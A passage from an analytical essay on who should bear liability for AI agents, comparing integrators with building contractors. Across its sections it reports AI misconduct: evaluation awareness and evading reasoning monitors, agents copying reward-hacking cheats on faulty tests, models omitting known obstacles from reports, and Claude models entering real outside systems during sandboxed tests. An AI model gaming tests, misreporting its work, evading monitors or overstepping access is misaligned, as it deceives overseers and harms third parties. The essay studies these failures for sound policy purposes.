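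The developer could limit this seemingly unfair exposure by refusing to supply medical agents to firms without adequate insurance. If the integrator had to carry $2 million of cover, the developer would owe nothing in this example. The developer can check integrators' insurance more easily than thousands of clinics can. The objection on Goldman's blog still applies to some extent, because developers might drop small integrators to avoid checking their insurance.

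The arrangement breaks down when the developer has no customer relationship. By 2026 Character.AI had cut its costs by adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of training its own. The maker of such a model cannot check who is using it or whether they are insured, and it may earn nothing from them. Making it cover their debts would mostly discourage developers from publishing models. For agents built on these models, compulsory insurance and a guarantee fund would have to cover the losses instead, and the integrator's customers would need to ask for proof of cover before buying.

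## Whether an AI integrator can inspect and control the parts

Insurance and guarantees determine whether a victim gets paid. Whether a liable integrator also prevents accidents depends on how well it can check and control what its suppliers provide. A building contractor faces the same problem, but some differences between buildings and AI agents weaken the case for one responsible integrator, and others strengthen it.

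### What a part is supposed to do

An engineer can specify what a wall tie must do, including how deep each end must sit in the mortar. A standard can be wrong, as J101 was at Robin Rigg, but the contractor can still check the part against it.

Wang and colleagues explain why a general-purpose model has no real equivalent. An AI system built for one task, such as credit scoring, has a clear target, a limited range of inputs and known answers, so different evaluators can repeat the same test. A general-purpose model learns broad patterns, for example by predicting the next word in a text, so it has no single task to test. Evaluators instead measure general abilities such as reasoning, often with questions that differ greatly from the work people give the model.

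Developers' published scores are also less dependable than the data sheet for a steel beam. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released on 3 September, included results from HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. On 22 September OpenAI corrected them because it had set up the test wrongly. An integrator who used these scores to choose a model for a medical agent between those dates would have relied on the wrong figures. The card also warns that readers should not generally compare its scores with those in earlier cards, because the tests and the grading change.

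Without a specification, the integrator cannot check the model as a contractor checks a beam, which weakens the case for making the integrator responsible. But the integrator chooses the model's task. Once it decides that the agent will renew prescriptions for blood-pressure tablets, there are right answers it can test for.

### Inspection before acceptance

A tie that is deep enough when inspected stays deep enough, but a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. It used 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every try and every variant,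 those five averaged 86%.

Kelly and colleagues built their questions from ones that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the 86% figure doesn't measure reliability in ordinary work. They also tested the models without tools or agent software. Still, an inspector who asked each question once would have found little wrong with the best models. Errors in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. The Utah renewal service relies on image reading to get the drug and dose from a patient's photograph.

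An integrator can use the same method on its own task. It could take 2,000 prescriptions with known answers, word each one four ways ("twice a day", "every 12 hours" and so on) and run each version four times. The 32,000 runs would cost $960 at the three cents a renewal assumed earlier. If none failed, a common statistical rule of thumb would put the true error rate below about one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The actual confidence would be lower, because the runs resemble one another and leave out cases the integrator did not think of. But any test set that included a twice-daily tablet would probably have exposed the doubled dose.

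Tests are less informative when a model behaves differently because it is being tested. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising tasks as tests, which is called evaluation awareness. It was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. OpenAI had cautioned in the September card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

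Manufacturers at Grenfell misled the market about fire tests, but the insulation burned the same way whether or not anyone was watching. An AI part may behave better during inspection, and an integrator has to allow for that. This probably matters little for a misread dose, since recognising a test would not make an ambiguous figure clearer. It matters more for behaviour such as ignoring a rule or hiding a failed step.

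One answer is to inspect the agent's real work, as doctors in Utah do when they sample its prescription renewals for actual patients each month. Inspecting a model before accepting it is still weaker than inspecting most building parts, which counts against relying on the integrator. But inspecting the finished agent at its job can be better than inspecting a finished building, since a contractor cannot test a school in 32,000 storms.

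### Parts that pass alone and fail together

Good parts can make a bad building, and good agents can make a bad team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code and failing or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that passed the faulty test, which its instructions forbade. Some agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work.

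| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that saw the cheats still copied them, which is troubling for anyone who relies on inspection. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

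A developer that tested its model alone would have reported a cheating rate of 7%. Vaid concludes that evaluations should let agents see one another's graded work. The experiments are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem. The cheating also did not always last, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem.

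*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* argues that audits must cover the whole chain as well as the model. In its example, an employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed" into a company's mental-health chatbot. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another firm's service classifies the case as a crisis, and a model writes a response to match, so a passing complaint about a busy week becomes a formal report. Each component does roughly what its maker intended, and an audit of any one of them might find nothing wrong.

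Faults that arise from combining parts are the difference between the two industries that most clearly strengthens the case for making the integrator responsible. Only the integrator has all the parts in one place, at least when it picks them in advance. An agent that finds its own tools as it works may create a combination that nobody has tested, and the same paper predicts that this will become more common.

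### Faults that nobody can trace to one part

After the collapse at Oxgangs, engineers could measure how far the ties reached into the mortar, but no one can inspect an adapted model in this way. After fine-tuning, the developer's work and the fine-tuner's are in the same set of numbers. *Cascading Effects* borrows a comparison with soup, in which a cook may be unable to tell which ingredient tastes wrong, and the fault may lie in the mixture. In a paper first released in June 2025, Wang and colleagues argue that responsibility is harder to assign when the work is spread across many firms.

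Investigators can still swap parts and compare the results. Suppose they run the prescription agent on 100 records like the patient's. The fine-tuned model misreads 40 and the developer's original model misreads 10, but neither misreads any if the database labels its figures as daily totals. Removing the fine-tuning would prevent 75% of the errors, and labelling the figures would prevent all of them. The experiment shows that each firm could have prevented errors, but it does not show how to divide the cost between them, because these shares add up to 175%.

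Publishing the model's weights would not solve this, according to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, because the software built around an open model may still sit in a part of the supply chain that the firm cannot see.

This is a strong reason for the patient to have one integrator to sue, since she would otherwise have to establish which supplier was responsible, and that may be impossible. The integrator faces the same problem when it tries to recover money from its suppliers. LU Simon could pass on nearly all of its loss at Lacrosse because the tribunal could work out what each consultant should have done. If a court cannot do the same for a blended model, the integrator's right of recourse may be worth little, and the law or the contracts would have to set each party's share of the loss in advance.

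### Parts that change after handover

Suppliers of models and databases can change them while an agent is using them, without telling the agent's owner, whereas nobody does this with the bricks in a finished school. According to a note in OpenAI's September card, the comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. A model can therefore keep its name while its behaviour changes, and an integrator's tests from January may apply to a version that its agent no longer uses.

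Refusing every change isn't safe either. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of attacks that hide instructions in web pages or documents to divert an agent, while GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%. Successful attacks fell from 377 to 21 in every 10,000. An integrator that kept the older model so that its test results stayed valid would leave its customers exposed to many more successful attacks.

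The practical response is to test again after each change, which costs less per customer when one integrator does it for all of them. Suppose the suppliers make seven changes a year and a full round of testing costs $20,000, including staff time. The integrator spends $140,000 a year, or $350 for each of its 400 clinics. A clinic that had assembled its own agent would have to spend the whole $140,000 or skip the tests.

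This works only if the integrator is notified of changes. It should preferably also be able to stay on the old version while it tests the new one. Without these protections, changes after handover weaken the case for holding it solely responsible, because it would be answering for a product that someone else had altered. A contractor has a comparable problem only during construction, when a supplier may substitute a cheaper panel.

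### One model in thousands of products

A careless bricklayer can spoil the walls of a few schools. A flawed shared standard can do much wider damage, as J101 did, but that damage spread gradually because each foundation took months to build. When a developer releases a popular model with a fault, the fault immediately reaches every product that uses the model.

GPT-6.2 is a current example. According to the system card's summary in Mowshowitz, both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. In the prescription case, such an agent might fail to reach the drug database, renew the prescription from an old record and report the job as finished. The clinics would have no reason to check, and the same thing could be happening at the customers of hundreds of other companies.

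The integrator with 400 clinics expected ten injuries a year, or slightly less than one a month. If a faulty update made injuries ten times as common for one month, the integrator would face about eight that month, costing about $1.7 million. If 100 integrators of the same size used the same model, the month would cost them about $170 million in total. Insurance depends on most customers not having accidents at the same time, so a shared fault could exhaust many integrators' cover at once.

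That weakens the case for making only integrators pay and leaves prevention partly with the developer, which can repair every product with one correction. Integrators are still useful for detection, because each would see all eight injuries across its 400 clinics, while at least 392 of those clinics would see none.

### Suppliers that do not need the customer

A main contractor can usually find another bricklayer, and it can withhold payment until the work is right. The integrator has less leverage over the model developer. It pays $60,000 a year on terms the developer wrote, and gains little by threatening to leave.

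In construction, too, a contractor that buys a branded board normally takes the manufacturer's product as it is. Rydon and Harley, for example, did not choose the chemistry of Celotex's insulation. A model developer is more like a board manufacturer than a subcontractor. This makes the comparison with construction more useful but less favourable to the single contract, because the parts that burned at Grenfell came from the suppliers the contractor could influence least.

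An integrator can still choose among models. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model copied cheats to some degree. But Vaid also cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The developer's name is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will copy cheats, and the integrator needs to run its own tests.

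Weak bargaining power counts against leaving the final cost with the integrator, though not against letting the patient sue it.

### Test environments that were not sealed

Events in the summer of 2026 showed that even the largest developers can be wrong about a part that someone else supplies. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, gives that date and reports three cases found in Anthropic's own records. In each, a Claude model entered an outside organisation's real systems during a test of its cybersecurity skills.

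An outside partner supplied the environment for Anthropic's tests. Anthropic said a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. They also ran without the safeguards built into Anthropic's released products, a practice Anthropic describes as standard for such tests. By 9 September the company had reported a fourth case. Paganini (2026) traces all four to the same partner's mistake in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*.

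On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a different kind of incident. Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

Anthropic identified the misconfiguration in the first group of cases but did not put all the blame on its partner. Its September assessment also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic promised to examine the institute's case in the same way. It has also hired METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently for at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. OpenAI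 tightened the controls on its own training and testing. None of these steps amounts to accepting legal liability, and the European Commission plans to investigate both companies.

In these tests Anthropic was in roughly the integrator's position, because it combined its own model with another firm's environment. It knew the model better than an ordinary integrator could, but still relied on a false assumption about the environment, much as the Edinburgh contractor did about its bricklayers.

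The incidents also show why somebody has to keep records of the whole system. Axios reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. Three cases is about one in every 47,000 runs, so a reviewer who sampled 500 runs would have had roughly a 1% chance of finding one. Anthropic could find them because it had kept the transcripts, but it looked only after OpenAI's disclosure.

### What the integrator does control

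Defenders of the single integrator can accept most of this and reply that a firm can limit the damage a part does without understanding the part. An integrator decides what the agent may access, what the logs record, which actions need a person's approval and which tasks the agent takes on. Similarly, an electrician fits a circuit breaker to limit the damage from faulty appliances without inspecting each one.

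Permissions were decisive in the summer's incidents, since a model without internet access cannot reach anyone else's systems. They also mattered at PocketOS, where the coding agent found a working access token that it did not need for its job. Limiting a model's internet access and access tokens does not require knowing why it behaves as it does.

Instructions also have large effects. In Vaid's experiments, one sentence telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat. Without that sentence, four of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. Warnings reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one honest warning, and two did after a second. Passing the work to a fresh agent with only the first agent's notes removed most of the carry-over of cheating to a new problem. The firm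 that sets up the team, not the model's developer, controls all of these things.

An integrator can sometimes compensate in the same way for a known fault in the model. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions described in the system card. OpenAI had both developed the model and integrated it, so it knew what to correct. Another company would have to read the card or discover the problem in its own logs.

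Human approval is the most familiar safeguard, but it is expensive if it covers everything. If a doctor who costs $150 an hour spent two minutes on each of the integrator's two million renewals, the checks would cost $10 million a year to prevent $2 million of injuries. If the software instead sent a doctor only the 3% of renewals in which the strength on the new order differs from the label on the old bottle, the checks would cost $300,000 and would break even if they prevented 15% of the injuries. This check would have caught the doubled dose, because the new order showed 50 milligrams and the old label read 25. Comparing the order with the database would have missed the error, because the database also showed 50.

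The integrator's strongest control is its choice of task. It can leave out drugs for which a wrong dose is quickly fatal, or refuse renewals after a recent change. Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators focus on how people use AI and on the whole chain of risk around each use, rather than on technical features of the model. An integrator is well placed to answer questions about a use and its risks because it chose that use.

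These controls can't make a poor model good, and any that block harmful actions will also block some useful ones. Customers take over some of the controls after the sale. The clinic in the prescription case had stopped asking a doctor to look at renewals. An integrator that lets customers turn off a safeguard needs to know when they do.
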